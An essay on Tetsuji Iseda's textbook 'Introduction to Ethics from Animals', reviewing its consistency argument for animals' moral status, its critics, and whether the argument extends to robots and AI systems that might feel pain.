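# Tetsuji Iseda's "Introduction to Ethics from Animals" and the moral status of machines

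## What is the book and who is its author?

*Introduction to Ethics from Animals* (in Japanese, *動物からの倫理学入門*) is a 2008 textbook by the Japanese philosopher Tetsuji Iseda, published by Nagoya University Press. It introduces moral philosophy through the practical question of what people owe to animals. Iseda starts with animals and introduces theories as readers need them to decide questions such as whether factory farming is wrong, whereas ethics textbooks usually set out the general theories first and then apply them to cases. In 2017 other Japanese philosophers published a textbook that starts from robots. Debates about the moral standing of robots and AI systems use much of the same vocabulary as debates about animals.

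### The author

Iseda (born 1968) studied ethics at Kyoto University, received a master's degree there in 1993, and then went to the University of Maryland for a doctorate in the history and philosophy of science. According to the *Curriculum Vitae of Tetsuji Iseda*, Iseda taught at Nagoya University from October 1999 to March 2008, moved to Kyoto University in April 2008, and has been a full professor there since April 2022. *Introduction to Ethics from Animals* came out in November 2008.

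Most of Iseda's books are about science. The earliest, from 2003, deals with pseudoscience, and later ones cover the social side of knowledge, critical thinking and the origins of the philosophy of science. Iseda has also written about ethics throughout this time. A 1996 paper discusses universalizability, the requirement that anyone who makes a moral judgement in one case make the same judgement in every case that is alike in morally relevant ways. A 2008 paper revises a theory of the British moral philosopher R. M. Hare, who did more than anyone to make that requirement central to ethics. Nobutsugu Kanzaki, in a review of Iseda's 2012 collection *倫理学的に考える* (Thinking in Terms of Ethical Theory), counts Iseda among Hare's devotees. Kanzaki quotes Iseda's explanation that philosophers dropped Hare because the ideas had come to look old-fashioned, not because anyone had examined them properly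 and moved past them. Iseda had spent about ten years bringing the usable parts back into use. This allegiance matters for the animal book because much of its argument that animals count morally relies on universalizability.

### The book and its reception

The book has 364 pages, including a 25-page bibliography that doubles as a reading guide. In a later article, *動物福祉と供養の倫理* (Animal Welfare and the Ethics of Kuyō), Iseda recommends the 2008 book for a more systematic treatment of everything in the article except its closing proposal about kuyō, Japanese memorial rites held for animals and for objects such as needles and dolls. These topics include the politics of animal protection, the main theories of right and wrong, the nature of moral judgement, and the case for animals that the Australian philosopher Peter Singer made famous, along with the usual objections to it. For the American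 philosopher Tom Regan, Singer's main rival among the defenders of animals, Iseda just refers readers to the book.

The textbook grew out of historical research. NII, the institute that keeps Japan's public database of research grants, lists it as an output of a project Iseda led in 2007 and 2008 on a Japanese animal ethics. Iseda had already been studying how animal protection reached Japan; the list *戦前動物愛護運動関係の論文* (Papers on the Prewar Animal Protection Movement) includes a 2006 article on the motives of Meiji-era (1868–1912) campaigners. In the month the textbook appeared, Iseda gave a talk in Sapporo titled "Why Do Japanese not Take Animal Rights Seriously?"

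That question helps explain why a book about animals is also a course in ethics. Iseda has the impression, without statistics to support it, that many Japanese people feel something is off in the way Western philosophers argue for animals. Learning the ethical theory behind the arguments is one way to find the source of this discomfort, and readers who still disagree will at least know which premise to reject.

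In *反種差別主義 VS 種の合理的配慮* (Anti-Speciesism versus Reasonable Consideration of Species, 2017), the philosopher Takashi Ikeda names the 2008 book and its manga successor as the representative introductions to animal ethics by a Japanese author. The paper contrasts Singer's position with an approach from phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that starts from lived experience, so Ikeda is not writing as a disciple. About 393 libraries in Japan's academic union catalogue hold Iseda's textbook.

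### Who can be wronged

A being has moral status when its interests count for their own sake in other people's decisions about how to treat it. Someone who scratches a neighbour's car wrongs only the neighbour, but someone who kicks the neighbour's dog may wrong the dog as well. Whether the dog itself can be wronged depends on whether it has moral status.

Philosophers call a being that can be wronged a moral patient, and a being that others can hold responsible for what it does a moral agent. Healthy adults are both. A newborn is only a moral patient, since people can mistreat it but nobody blames it for crying at night. If animals have moral status, nearly all of them are also only moral patients. The fact that a dog has no duties is therefore not enough reason to dismiss the subject, since people may still have duties to the dog.

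People disagree about what gives a being moral status. On Singer's view, as Ikeda summarises it, moral status depends on the individual's mental capacities, not its species. The capacity that matters most in these debates is sentience, the ability to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. For example, a mouse is very probably sentient, but a stone is not.

### Theories of right and wrong

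Iseda explains the two main branches of ethics with a story. A foreigner stops you in the street and asks for something in a language you barely follow. You work out that the person wants the station, then look up where it is and point the way. Working out what the question means corresponds to metaethics, which studies what people are doing when they call something "good" or say somebody "ought" to act. Finding the way to the station corresponds to normative ethics, which tries to work out what people should do.

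The story also shows why metaethics is necessary. Two passers-by disagree if one says the station is to the left and the other says it is to the right. If the second is instead saying that the city hall is to the right, they don't disagree, but they may argue for some time before they notice. Iseda warns that this often happens with abstract words like "good".

Normative ethics has not settled on a single theory. In Iseda's view, this is because what people call morality is a collection of conflicting ideas, and each theory is based on a different part of it. The three dominant families of theory differ over what makes an act right or wrong.

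Consequentialists judge an act by its results. Utilitarianism, the best-known version and the one Singer holds, judges an act by whether it promotes happiness. In duty-based ethics, the kind of act matters more than its results. Regan's theory, for example, rests on a duty to respect every "subject of a life", a being with beliefs, desires, memories and a character of its own, which includes most mammals. Virtue ethicists focus on the character and motives of the person who acts. Lists of virtues vary by culture, from the courage, wisdom, temperance and justice of the Greeks to the five constant virtues of Confucianism. Iseda's article covers virtue ethics only briefly because it played hardly any part in the rise of the animal rights movement.

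Suppose a company wants to test a shampoo on rabbits' eyes. A utilitarian weighs the rabbits' pain against the benefit to people of one more shampoo, and would almost certainly reject the test, though a large enough benefit could change that answer. A follower of Regan refuses to weigh the two, because a rabbit is a subject of a life and not a resource. A virtue ethicist asks what sort of person would hurt a rabbit for the sake of shampoo. All three may condemn the test, but they would disagree about a medical experiment that saved thousands of lives.

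Iseda also sorts ethical theories by the source of responsibility. Most theories in the English-speaking tradition are universal. In these theories, happiness, or being the subject of a life, has value wherever it occurs, and that value creates responsibilities for everyone. In a minority view, which Nietzsche comes close to, ethics is a responsibility to oneself, for instance to develop one's own abilities. In relational ethics, of which the ethics of care is the standard example, duties arise from a particular relationship, as a parent's duties arise from the child's dependence. A starving stray on the far side of the country has the same claim to consideration as the dog at home under a universal theory, but may have none under a purely relational one.

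### Welfare, rights and liberation

Iseda carefully distinguishes animal welfare, the animal rights movement and the theory of animal liberation, because they have different supporters, who ask for different things. People outside the field tend to confuse the three.

Animal welfare is a movement to improve the treatment of animals that people use, led mostly by scientists who experiment on animals and by the livestock industry. Welfare reformers accept the farm and the laboratory as given and try to improve the animals' lives there. The movement's landmarks include the "three Rs" of the 1950s and the "five freedoms" of the 1960s and 1970s. Under the three Rs, experimenters should replace animals where they can, reduce the number they use, and refine their procedures to cause less pain. The five freedoms are freedom from hunger and thirst, from discomfort, from pain and disease, and from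 fear, plus the freedom to behave normally.

Animal rights activists reject that starting point. They argue that denying animals all rights merely because they belong to another species is speciesism, the same type of prejudice as racism. They therefore want to end, or nearly end, factory farming and animal experiments, especially cosmetics testing, and they condemn fur and sport hunting as inhumane.

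Animal liberation, in Iseda's usage, is the philosophical theory behind the animal rights movement, chiefly the work of Singer and Regan. It is unrelated to the Animal Liberation Front, a militant group. Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) launched the movement, but Singer is a utilitarian who bases his case on suffering and interests rather than rights. The activist Richard Ryder coined "speciesism", the movement's most famous word, and it spread through Singer's review of a book to which Ryder had contributed.

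The movements also helped each other advance. Welfare standards rose quickly from the 1980s, and Iseda credits the activists. By publicising the misery of laboratory and farm animals, sometimes with hidden cameras, they forced scientists and farmers to show that regulation could reduce suffering without abolition. As evidence, Iseda notes that hardly anyone mentioned the three Rs for some twenty years, until the idea caught on just as the rights movement grew strong. Iseda admits that the causal link is hard to prove. The timing would also fit a general tightening of research rules in that period, though it is hard to see why the three Rs would have caught on so late without some outside pressure.

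### The manga textbook and the online course

In 2015 Iseda published *マンガで学ぶ動物倫理* (Learning Animal Ethics through Manga), a 151-page book for younger readers with comics by Natsutaka. Rintarō, a second-year high-school student, becomes a "creature detective" with a classmate, and clients bring them cases. A written lecture follows each comic. The ten chapters cover the training of pets, culling and neutering, cosmetics tests, meat and intensive farming, zoos, invasive species, medical experiments, damage by wild animals, dolphin and whale hunting, and the rights of humans and animals.

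Kyoto University then put much of this online in English, as a free five-week edX course called "Introduction to Animal Ethics". The course opened on 18 January 2018 with the notice *MOOC offered by Prof. Tetsuji Iseda started today!*, and a 2022 notice with the same title announced another run that April. The weekly topics match the first five chapters of the manga book. The university's flyer, *KyotoUx 010x*, names Iseda as the instructor and advertises two unusual features. The cases come from Japan, so students also learn something about Japanese culture, and manga set the scenes. It opens with puzzles about consistency, such as why many people who eat pigs condemn those who eat dogs, and what separates a laboratory mouse from a pet hamster. In the syllabus on the course directory My Mooc, the week on farm animals ends by asking whether being thankful to animals means that people can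 do whatever they want with them, a question Iseda also raises about the memorial rites.

Kōji Asano, a philosopher at the Toyota Technological Institute, was delighted with the manga book. Asano's 2016 review of *マンガで学ぶ動物倫理* calls it astonishingly good and even moving, though Asano would have put one of the chapters elsewhere and objects at some length to Iseda's rejection of animal rights. (Iseda later wrote about the genre too, in *Is A Vegetarian Philosopher's Introduction to Animal Ethics a Good Introduction?* (2021), a discussion paper from Asano's institute.) What interested Asano most was the last chapter, where Iseda lays out six positions open to somebody who has to square human rights with the treatment of animals:

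1. Insist without explanation that only humans have rights, which is plain speciesism.
2. Find a feature that grounds human rights and that other animals lack.
3. Name such a feature, for example language, and accept that humans without it have no human rights.
4. Give equivalent rights to the animals that share the relevant feature.
5. Give animals rights of a lower grade.
6. Give up talk of rights and be a utilitarian.

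Rintarō rejects the terms of the puzzle and says that human rights are a convention with no deeper basis. The other characters reject this, but Iseda, after weighing the strengths and weaknesses of the six positions, remarks that the boy may not be so far wrong. Asano suspects that Iseda's real view is close to this, that human rights exist as an agreement already in force and natural rights do not exist. Asano also reads the ending as a deadlock, in which Iseda can neither give up human rights nor accept any of the six ways of defending them.

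Asano mainly criticizes Iseda for accepting animal welfare but rejecting animal rights, arguing that welfare leads to rights. Asano reasons that if less pain is better, having no pain is best. The five freedoms do not include freedom from death, but a killed animal can no longer behave normally. Asano adds that death is surely the greatest harm to anyone's welfare, which is why the law punishes murder more severely than injury.

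Asano's step about pain has limited force because it does not rule out a painless death. The step about death is harder to answer. Iseda reports Singer's reply that most animals have no concept of the future and cannot want to go on living, so a painless death takes away nothing they wanted. The comparison with murder does not answer this, since murder victims did want to live. Asano could respond that an animal loses the good days it would have had, whether or not it could look forward to them.

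## How does the book argue that animals count morally?

Iseda's case for animals is an argument from consistency. People already accept that they must not harm other people, including infants and people with severe dementia. In Iseda's view, they cannot then leave animals out without a double standard. Iseda's later article on animal welfare and kuyō, which stands in for the book here, gives a condensed version. In steps, it runs:

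1. Every human, marginal cases included, has a basic claim not to be harmed.
2. Moral judgements must be universalizable, which rules out double standards.
3. Many animals feel pleasure and pain, so people can harm them.
4. No ability that supposedly sets humans apart belongs to every human and to no animal.
5. So animals have a similar claim not to be harmed.

Iseda considers the conclusion almost unavoidable for anyone who grants the premises. It is also fairly modest, since it gives animals something like a right not to be harmed, but far from all the rights that people have.

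### Double standards

Iseda illustrates universalizability with an opposition politician who demands that the prime minister resign over a careless remark. If the politician's party then wins an election, its own prime minister makes a similar remark, and the politician sees no need for a resignation, the earlier demand was never a moral judgement. Similarly, someone who says that humans may use animals as they please because humans are more intelligent is relying on a general rule that the more intelligent may use the less intelligent as they please. To be consistent, the speaker must accept that rule even when imagining life as the less intelligent party.

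Universalizability doesn't require everyone to agree, and it leaves open which differences matter. A parent can say "I must look after you because you are my child" and deny owing the same care to a stranger's child. This isn't a double standard, because the parent treats the relationship as the relevant difference. Consistency alone therefore doesn't lead to step 5. The argument also depends heavily on step 1, which protects every human regardless of relationship.

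### An infant and a dog

If people owe nothing to beings that cannot speak, a laboratory may drip shampoo into a dog's eyes. But a six-month-old baby cannot speak either, so the same rule would let the laboratory do this to the baby. Almost nobody accepts that, so anyone who holds the rule has to drop it or find some other difference between the baby and the dog.

The speaker could say that the baby counts because it will probably learn to talk, but that reason doesn't cover somebody with advanced dementia who has lost speech for good. Adding that this person used to talk still leaves out people with severe brain conditions who never talk at any age.

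Another response is to judge individuals by their kind. On this view, humans are the kind of being that reasons and talks, so every human counts morally, whatever that person can do. Sayuri Kubota discusses this argument in *動物倫理と広く共有された道徳的信念* (Animal Ethics and Widely Shared Moral Beliefs), a study of the literary scholar and animal ethicist Tzachi Zamir. Zamir objects that it protects disabled people only because they happen to belong to the right species, and ignores that they themselves can be happy or in pain.

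### Three replies

Critics also appeal to special human abilities other than speech. Some regard ethics as a kind of agreement, so they think nobody has duties to a being that cannot understand a promise. Iseda answers, as before, that babies cannot understand promises either. The idea of a social contract may not favour the critics anyway. The philosopher Mark Rowlands uses it to defend animal rights, although Makoto Kureha notes in a review of Rowlands's *Animal Rights* that people had taken it to count against them.

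Another reply is that the comparison with racism fails because species exist in nature, while races have no biological basis. Iseda interprets this reply as claiming that genetic differences can justify different treatment. But people also differ genetically from one another, so a racist could use the same claim to defend discrimination based on genes for skin colour. Critics who reject this reasoning among humans but accept it between humans and animals appear to have a double standard.

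Much of the argument depends on this answer, because step 4 rules out only abilities. Being human is not an ability, and it separates every human from every animal. Iseda's answer isn't conclusive, since a critic can insist that the boundary between species matters and that small genetic differences within a species don't. The critic then has to explain why that boundary matters morally. Saying that we are on this side of it isn't enough, since a racist could say the same about race.

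The third reply is that a theory condemning the use of animals is unrealistic because people live by using them, whereas society has already rejected racism and sexism. Iseda answers that a slave owner could have said the same to an abolitionist two hundred years ago. Anyone who thinks that the existence of slavery did nothing to justify it must say the same about present uses of animals. Existing practice therefore cannot justify using animals, though a realist can still argue about how quickly farms and laboratories could change.

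Someone could also reject the demand for consistency itself. Iseda suspects that many Japanese people may not expect moral judgements to be consistent, and admits that those who drop this expectation need not worry about animal liberation. But they lose universalizability, which is one of the few tools for reasoning about moral questions at all. Those who also reject absolute rights as a foreign import risk undermining human rights, on which democratic societies depend.

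### Singer and Regan

The five steps don't depend on a complete theory of right and wrong. Singer and Regan each offer one, and they disagree most clearly about killing.

Singer's basic principle is equal consideration of interests, which means that similar interests get equal weight, no matter who has them. If a blow hurts a pig as much as it hurts a child, the two pains count equally. As Kubota explains, Singer holds that a being must be able to feel pleasure or pain to have interests, and that any being that can feel them has at least some interests. Iseda describes these interests in terms of preference satisfaction, so a being benefits when what it wants happens and is harmed when it doesn't.

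Singer bases his view of painless death on this account. If every interest corresponds to a want, animals with no idea of themselves or of the future have no interest in survival, because they cannot want it. Killing them therefore does not in itself harm them. His case against factory farming still holds, because it rests on the animals' suffering while they are alive.

Iseda admires how Singer applies a very abstract theory to killing with hardly any adjustment. This leaves less room for arbitrary choices, and the reasons for accepting the theory also support the result. But the result assumes that a being must have a concept of survival to want to survive. A hen running from a fox certainly wants something, and it isn't obvious why we shouldn't say it wants to stay alive. Newborn babies have no concept of the future either, so the same reasoning implies that a painless death doesn't harm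 them, which fits badly with step 1.

Enrique Utria (2013), in *Utilitarisme*, finds several substantial changes in the structure of Singer's utilitarianism since 1975. Iseda cites the second edition of Singer's *Practical Ethics*, from 1993.

Regan starts from the individual, whose value does not depend on how good or bad its experiences are. Kubota gives the full list of what makes a being a "subject of a life":

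- beliefs and desires
- perception and memory
- a sense of the future, including its own
- an emotional life, with pleasures and pains
- preferences and an interest in its own welfare
- the ability to act in pursuit of its goals
- an identity that lasts over time
- a life that goes well or badly for it, whatever its use to others

Regan holds that humans and normal mammals aged one year or more meet these conditions, and that they all have equal inherent value.

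Unlike Singer, Regan says that even a painless death harms a dog, because it takes away every later chance of satisfaction. They disagree partly about the facts, since Regan thinks ordinary adult mammals have a sense of their own future.

Regan thinks a person's death is worse than a dog's. In a well-known thought experiment, four normal adults and a dog are in a lifeboat that can carry only four of them, and all will die unless one goes overboard. Regan would sacrifice the dog because of a "worse-off principle", for which Kubota also refers readers to pages 118–119 of Iseda's book. Suppose one option does 125 units of harm to one person, and another does one unit of harm to each of a thousand people. Regan chooses the second, although its total harm is eight times as large, because nobody suffers the total. He compares how much the worst-off individual would lose under each option, and in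 the lifeboat any of the humans would lose more by dying than the dog would. Kubota thinks this fits poorly with the strong rights that Regan gives to animals.

### Iseda's own theory

Hare tried to derive preference utilitarianism from the logic of moral words, with universalizability as a central premise. *Preference Utilitarianism and Universalizability Thesis* (Iseda 1996) identifies two weak points in this argument. First, Hare doesn't argue sufficiently for a premise he needs, that knowing another person's experience means representing that person's preference. Second, even with this premise, the argument leaves a slight gap that lets people avoid its conclusion. A person can therefore accept the consistency argument about animals without becoming a utilitarian.

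Iseda still wanted to use utilitarianism for some problems. The list *Writings in English* includes an April 2008 paper, published seven months before the textbook, that proposes "unsettled-domain utilitarianism". It revises Hare's two-level theory, which Hideyuki Yahata (2014) explains in *倫理学における判断力の問題（4）* (Problems of Judgment in Ethics). At the intuitive level, people follow simple rules learned growing up, such as not lying. At the critical level, they work out what would be best for everyone affected, by imagining being in each one's place. Few people have the time or ability to do this often. Hare uses critical thinking mainly to choose the everyday rules and to decide what to do when they conflict.

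Iseda uses utilitarianism to settle conflicts but not to choose rules, because many objections to utilitarianism arise from using it to choose them. In an example that Kanzaki quotes, a utilitarian choosing rules might forbid killing an innocent person unless two million people want that person dead. Iseda therefore accepts existing rules, provided that most of the community shares them and they don't conflict. Some existing rules also set priorities, for instance that killing an innocent person is far worse than lying. Together these rules define the settled domain. Problems they cannot resolve, such as dilemmas created by new technology, belong to the unsettled domain, where people should choose the option that does most for the happiness of those concerned.

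Kanzaki objects that Iseda gives up defending utilitarianism in the settled domain because its answers there can be so unpleasant, but trusts it in the unsettled domain because it always gives some answer. Kanzaki compares this to trusting a compass in unmapped country just because it always points somewhere, even though it often points the wrong way in districts with a reliable map. Kanzaki adds that sometimes no rule applies at all, and a critical level that only settles conflicts between rules cannot help then. Iseda could tell people to compare the available options directly, but they would then be relying on utilitarianism again.

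Neither Kanzaki nor Yahata applies the theory to animals, and it fits awkwardly with the five steps. Most people accept eating meat. If this puts eating meat in the settled domain, the theory doesn't challenge it, even though Iseda tells the realist that existing practice justifies nothing. Yahata lists a related objection that Iseda tries to answer, that utilitarianism would lose its value as a tool of reform. One possible solution is to appeal to another rule most people share, that nobody should make animals suffer needlessly. Intensive farming conflicts with this rule, so the question moves into the unsettled domain, where a utilitarian would count the animals' suffering.

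### Does the argument rank people by ability?

Ikeda complains that both of Iseda's introductions give Singer an important place without critically examining his comparison with racism or what his theory implies for people with intellectual disabilities. Ikeda draws on the American philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter has such a disability. Ikeda sees racism as essentially drawing up a list of desirable inner qualities and denying moral status to groups that supposedly lack them. The Nazis, for example, listed the qualities of a true Aryan and killed disabled Germans who didn't have them. Singer and the philosopher Jeff McMahan also rank individuals by inner qualities, such as self-awareness, so Ikeda thinks their method resembles the racism they oppose. An anti-racist who followed it would grant equal moral status only to people of colour who had the qualities white people prized in themselves,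 and would demote any white people who lacked them, whereas real campaigns demanded rights for all women and all people of colour.

Ikeda's alternative, "reasonable consideration of species," takes its name from Japanese disability law, which since April 2016 has required "reasonable accommodation" of people's different needs. Under that standard, treating everyone identically is a form of discrimination. Ikeda's approach would likewise start from how each kind of animal lives and flourishes in its environment. Taking a clever chimpanzee from its group to teach it human language would be abuse, because chimpanzees flourish among chimpanzees. A disabled child has only the human community to turn to, so people should do everything they can to include that child in it.

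The objection is stronger against Singer and McMahan than against the five steps. Ikeda argues that anyone who accepts their defence of animals must also accept their view that killing some severely disabled newborns is permissible. But Iseda's argument begins with a claim that every human has, and it raises the standing of animals without lowering anyone else's. The difficulty returns only with the preference account of killing, under which newborns have no interest in survival. Although differences between species are a good reason to give a chimpanzee and a child different lives, they don't justify ignoring the chimpanzee's pain. Ikeda thinks that considering species could lead to many of Singer's practical conclusions, including an end to factory farming.

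The sociologist Shin'ya Tateiwa objects that Singer's criteria are human-centred. As Yasunobu Nozaki reports in a 2024 article on Tateiwa's *人命の特別を言わず／言う* (Not Saying and Saying That Human Life Is Special), Tateiwa gives two arguments: humans thought up the criteria, and reason and consciousness are attributes that most humans have. Humans think up every moral criterion, including Tateiwa's, so the first argument would count against all of them. The second is a fair objection to using reason as a criterion, but a weaker objection to using the capacity for pain, which humans share with many animals.

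### Starting from what people already believe

Kubota worries that theories like Singer's and Regan's put people off by stressing equality between humans and animals. Most people feel sure that a human should come first in at least some emergencies. Defenders of animals sound unreasonable if they deny this and inconsistent if they admit it.

Zamir separates helping from harming, a solution Kubota finds persuasive. Parents may put their own child's interests first, but this doesn't entitle them to injure other children. Similarly, people may attend to even trivial human interests before helping animals, but they may not actively sacrifice an animal's life for anything less than human survival. Someone can therefore save the human in the lifeboat and still want to abolish factory farming. Liberation conflicts only with a much stronger speciesism, the view that human interests unrelated to survival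 justify seriously harming animals.

Zamir also does without the concept of moral status. Singer and Regan first establish that animals have it and then derive limits on how people may treat them. For Zamir, the fact that a being can suffer is already a reason to limit what people do to it. Both vegetarians and meat-eaters believe that animals differ from mere things, that they feel pain, that this pain matters, and that it sometimes outweighs even a strong human pleasure. They also believe that killing an animal, even painlessly, harms it and so needs a justification. Anyone who denies one of these beliefs has to argue against it. The belief about killing contradicts the conclusion Iseda draws from Singer, and it is probably closer to how most people think about their pets.

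Japanese law gives some evidence that people share these beliefs. In *反動物実験論* (Against Animal Experiments), Asano points to Article 2 of the animal welfare act, which forbids anyone to kill, injure or torment animals *midari ni*, roughly "without good reason". Asano says the dispute is over what counts as a good reason. Similarly, the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and ethics* (1998) says that virtually everyone accepts that causing suffering requires a sufficient justification, yet applying this principle consistently seems to lead at least to giving up factory-farmed meat.

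An argument that starts from shared beliefs must still be consistent. Zamir still asks what moral reason could stop people from extending their concern about human pain to animals, and uses marginal cases against critics who cite the power of reasoning. Readers have to accept less than they would with a general theory, but the argument is also less effective against those who don't share the beliefs. Kubota accepts that nobody can decisively refute a person who insists on killing animals for minor human benefits. Kubota also accepts that nobody can prove by argument that animals suffer, but thinks people may legitimately come to believe it by living with animals or reading fiction about them.

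## Does the same argument apply to robots and AI systems?

The argument applies to a robot or an AI system only if it can feel pleasure or pain. If so, ignoring its pain merely because it is a machine would be wrong. The argument cannot show that any machine has such feelings, and most of the dispute is about whether any does.

### What Iseda has said about machines

Iseda does not seem to have published anything on whether people can wrong a machine. NII's *Iseda Tetuji 伊勢田 哲治*, a record of Iseda's grant-funded research, lists 237 books, papers and talks, including some duplicates. None of the titles is about the moral status of robots or AI systems. The closest is a June 2016 talk at a symposium on how information technology and the manipulation of life might change people's idea of humanity, but its title refers to worries about the impact on humans rather than duties to machines. Iseda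 also took part in a 2016–2018 project on whether society would accept self-driving cars. Iseda may have raised the question in a talk whose title doesn't mention it, or in work done without a grant, which the record leaves out.

CAPE, Kyoto University's centre for applied philosophy, lists Iseda as a member and has a project on robot philosophy. The centre predicts on its website that humans and robots will soon live together in society, and that this will bring philosophers challenges and insights. This is the centre's view, not necessarily Iseda's. Iseda's article on kuyō bases responsibility on the relationship between those who sacrifice and those they sacrifice, but it is about animals.

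Two of Iseda's colleagues, Nobutsugu Kanzaki and Minao Kukita, went further by co-writing the 2017 textbook that starts from robots. Kanzaki, who reviewed Iseda's collected essays, is recorded as Iseda's partner on five projects, and Kukita on three.

### The five steps with a machine

Suppose engineers built a robot dog that really felt pain when someone kicked it. Iseda's argument would then run:

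1. Every human has a basic claim not to be harmed.
2. Moral judgements must be universalizable.
3. This robot feels pleasure and pain, so people can harm it.
4. No difference between the robot and a human justifies ignoring its pain.
5. So the robot has a similar claim not to be harmed.

Iseda did not write this version, which is inferred from his argument about animals. Step 4 had to change because the original says there is no ability that every human has and every animal lacks, but the obvious differences between a human and a robot dog are not abilities. People built the robot, it is made of metal and plastic, and it isn't alive. Anyone who thinks one of these facts makes it acceptable to kick the robot has to explain why, just as a critic who appeals to species does.

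The fact that people made a robot or AI system is a weak reason to deny it moral consideration. Breeders made the pug what it is, but that doesn't entitle them to hurt one. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza even argue that people might owe an AI system more consideration than they owe other humans, because they created it on purpose and chose its characteristics. Jirō Inohara describes their 2015 paper in a survey, *ロボットの道徳的地位をめぐる近年の議論* (Recent Debates on the Moral Status of Robots, 2022).

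Being alive is a better candidate, since it separates every human and every animal from the robot. A critic could mean that only living things can feel, but that is an objection to step 3, because it denies that the robot has any pain to ignore. The critic could instead mean that the robot's pain would be real but wouldn't matter. That is much harder to accept, because pain is bad for whoever has it, and it isn't clear what being alive would add.

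Other differences affect what would harm the robot. If its owner can restore it from a backup, switching it off for a month may do it very little harm. A dog has no backup, so a sensible rule might be less strict about switching off robots than about killing dogs, but it would be no less strict about causing robots pain.

Schwitzgebel and Garza defend the moral status of robots with a principle very close to universalizability. The principle is that if one being deserves a certain degree of moral consideration and another doesn't, some relevant difference between them must explain why. Schwitzgebel and Garza, not Iseda, therefore deserve the credit for applying this kind of argument to machines.

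Cleverness makes no difference to the argument. A chatbot talks far better than a baby or a dog, but the argument from marginal cases has already shown that a being can have a claim without being able to talk. Nothing in the five steps suggests that being able to talk is enough to have one.

### Goals without feelings

A delivery robot might plan its route, steer around obstacles and return to its charger when the battery runs low, yet feel nothing. If somebody blocks the pavement and the parcel never arrives, has anything bad happened to the robot?

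If moral status depends on sentience, the argument does not apply to robots and AI systems. If it depends on having preferences that can be satisfied, the answer depends on whether, for example, a delivery robot *wants* to deliver its parcel. With animals, the two views rarely differ on which ones count, since a caged fox wants to get out and also suffers because it can't. Iseda can therefore describe animals' interests in terms of what they want without saying whether wanting requires feeling, but we have to answer that question to decide whether machines count.

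One answer is that only beings that can feel have wants in the morally important sense. This fits Singer's account of interests and step 3, which both depend on pleasure and pain. On this view, the delivery robot has no more moral status than a thermostat. But preferences then have a smaller role than the theory's name suggests, because they only determine what is good or bad for beings that can feel, and not which beings count morally.

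The other answer is that goals matter morally even without feelings. In that case a chess program might be worse off for losing, and a company could create a million beings with frustrated wants by giving an impossible task to each of a million copies of a program.

Whether goals count without feelings matters most for killing, because Singer thinks a painless death harms only those who can look ahead and want to survive. An AI agent that schedules a week of work represents the future in more detail than a hen does. If goals count without feelings, and the agent's plans depend on its continuing to run, switching it off could harm it even though painless slaughter doesn't harm the hen. Neither Singer nor Iseda draws this conclusion, which follows from combining Singer's account of killing with a very broad idea of wanting. I think it is a good reason to reject that idea.

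Iseda's own theory, unsettled-domain utilitarianism, doesn't remove the difficulty. A robot that feels pain seems to belong in the unsettled domain, because no widely shared rule covers it. This too is an inference, since Iseda hasn't placed machines in either domain. Someone could reply that the matter is already settled, since nearly everyone agrees that owners may do what they like with their machines. Even if that reply fails, a utilitarian would still have to know whether the robot has any happiness to count.

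### From agents to patients

Inohara explains that animal ethics took it almost for granted that animals are moral patients, whereas robot ethics began by asking whether a robot could be a moral agent. The recent debate started with a paper that Colin Allen and colleagues published in 2000. They asked which principles an artificial moral agent should follow and what would make a machine a moral agent. Following a programmed rule might be enough, or perhaps the machine would also have to think about the rule, or even be able to break it deliberately.

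There were practical reasons to start with agents. In *日本におけるロボット倫理学* (Robot Ethics in Japan, 2013), Shinpei Okamoto describes the dispute over robot weapons as especially important in the field. Human Rights Watch called for international regulation of autonomous weapons in November 2012, while Ronald Arkin had argued that robots might commit fewer war crimes than human soldiers. People in that dispute worried about what the robots would do to humans.

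Philosophers have also disagreed about whether a moral agent must have feelings. Kenneth Himma argued in 2009 that it must be conscious. He reasoned that an agent must be able to bear responsibility, that responsibility makes sense only if others can reward or punish the agent, and that punishment is by definition meant to cause an unpleasant mental state. He left open whether an AI system could be conscious, because people face a similar problem in knowing about one another's minds. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders had argued in 2004 that a machine can be an agent as long as people can identify it as the source of actions with good or bad results. A machine that feels nothing could then be an agent without being a patient, which is the reverse of a newborn's position.

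When philosophers began asking whether robots could be moral patients, they took sentience from animal ethics as the leading criterion. Inohara points out that robots do worse by this standard than most animals, and in 2022 saw little prospect of sentient robots in the near future. Manufacturers who learned how to build a sentient robot might also be able to choose not to, whereas pig farmers can't choose whether their pigs are sentient.

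Joanna Bryson argued in 2010 that robots should be "slaves" with no claim to moral consideration. Inohara reads this as a warning, not a defence of slavery. On this reading, treating robots as people would turn their work into real slavery, so they should remain mere servants. People also build robots to do work they don't want to do themselves, and it would be perverse to devote resources to robot rights that could have gone to humans whose rights are still poorly protected. These are good reasons not to build a robot that suffers, but they don't justify hurting one if somebody builds it anyway.

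Philosophers also disagree about whether animals are a useful comparison. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio call the analogy misleading. Kate Darling defends it, partly because many successful animal protection laws owed more to public feeling than to biological criteria. Darling may be right about the history, but it doesn't show which animals deserved protection.

### The robot textbook

The 2017 textbook *ロボットからの倫理学入門* (Introduction to Ethics from Robots), by Kukita, Kanzaki and Taku Sasaki, covers robots as both agents and patients. Its Japanese title differs from Iseda's by one word, and Nagoya University Press published both books. The resemblance suggests that Iseda's book was the model, but Gengen Kusano's 2017 review of the robot book doesn't mention a connection.

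Kusano, a science-fiction writer, divides the book into four chapters on theory and four on practical problems. The theory chapters discuss what makes a robot an agent, which rules it should follow, whether it can be responsible, and whether it can be a moral patient. The practical chapters cover social robots, privacy, autonomous weapons and work, including the rights and responsibilities robots might have as workers.

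In the chapter on patients, the authors point out that environmental and animal ethics have already extended moral concern beyond humans. They think this happened because problems arose that made it necessary. Robots haven't yet created such a problem, but one day somebody may build a robot that people have to treat as a moral patient.

The authors' position is cautious, but they don't say when a problem begins. Hens suffered in cages before philosophers wrote about them, and by Iseda's argument the hens had a moral claim all along. If a problem arises only when people notice the suffering, the authors have explained why moral concern grew, but not whether it should have grown sooner. If the suffering itself is the problem, they agree with Iseda, and the case for robots can't be made without evidence that a robot can suffer.

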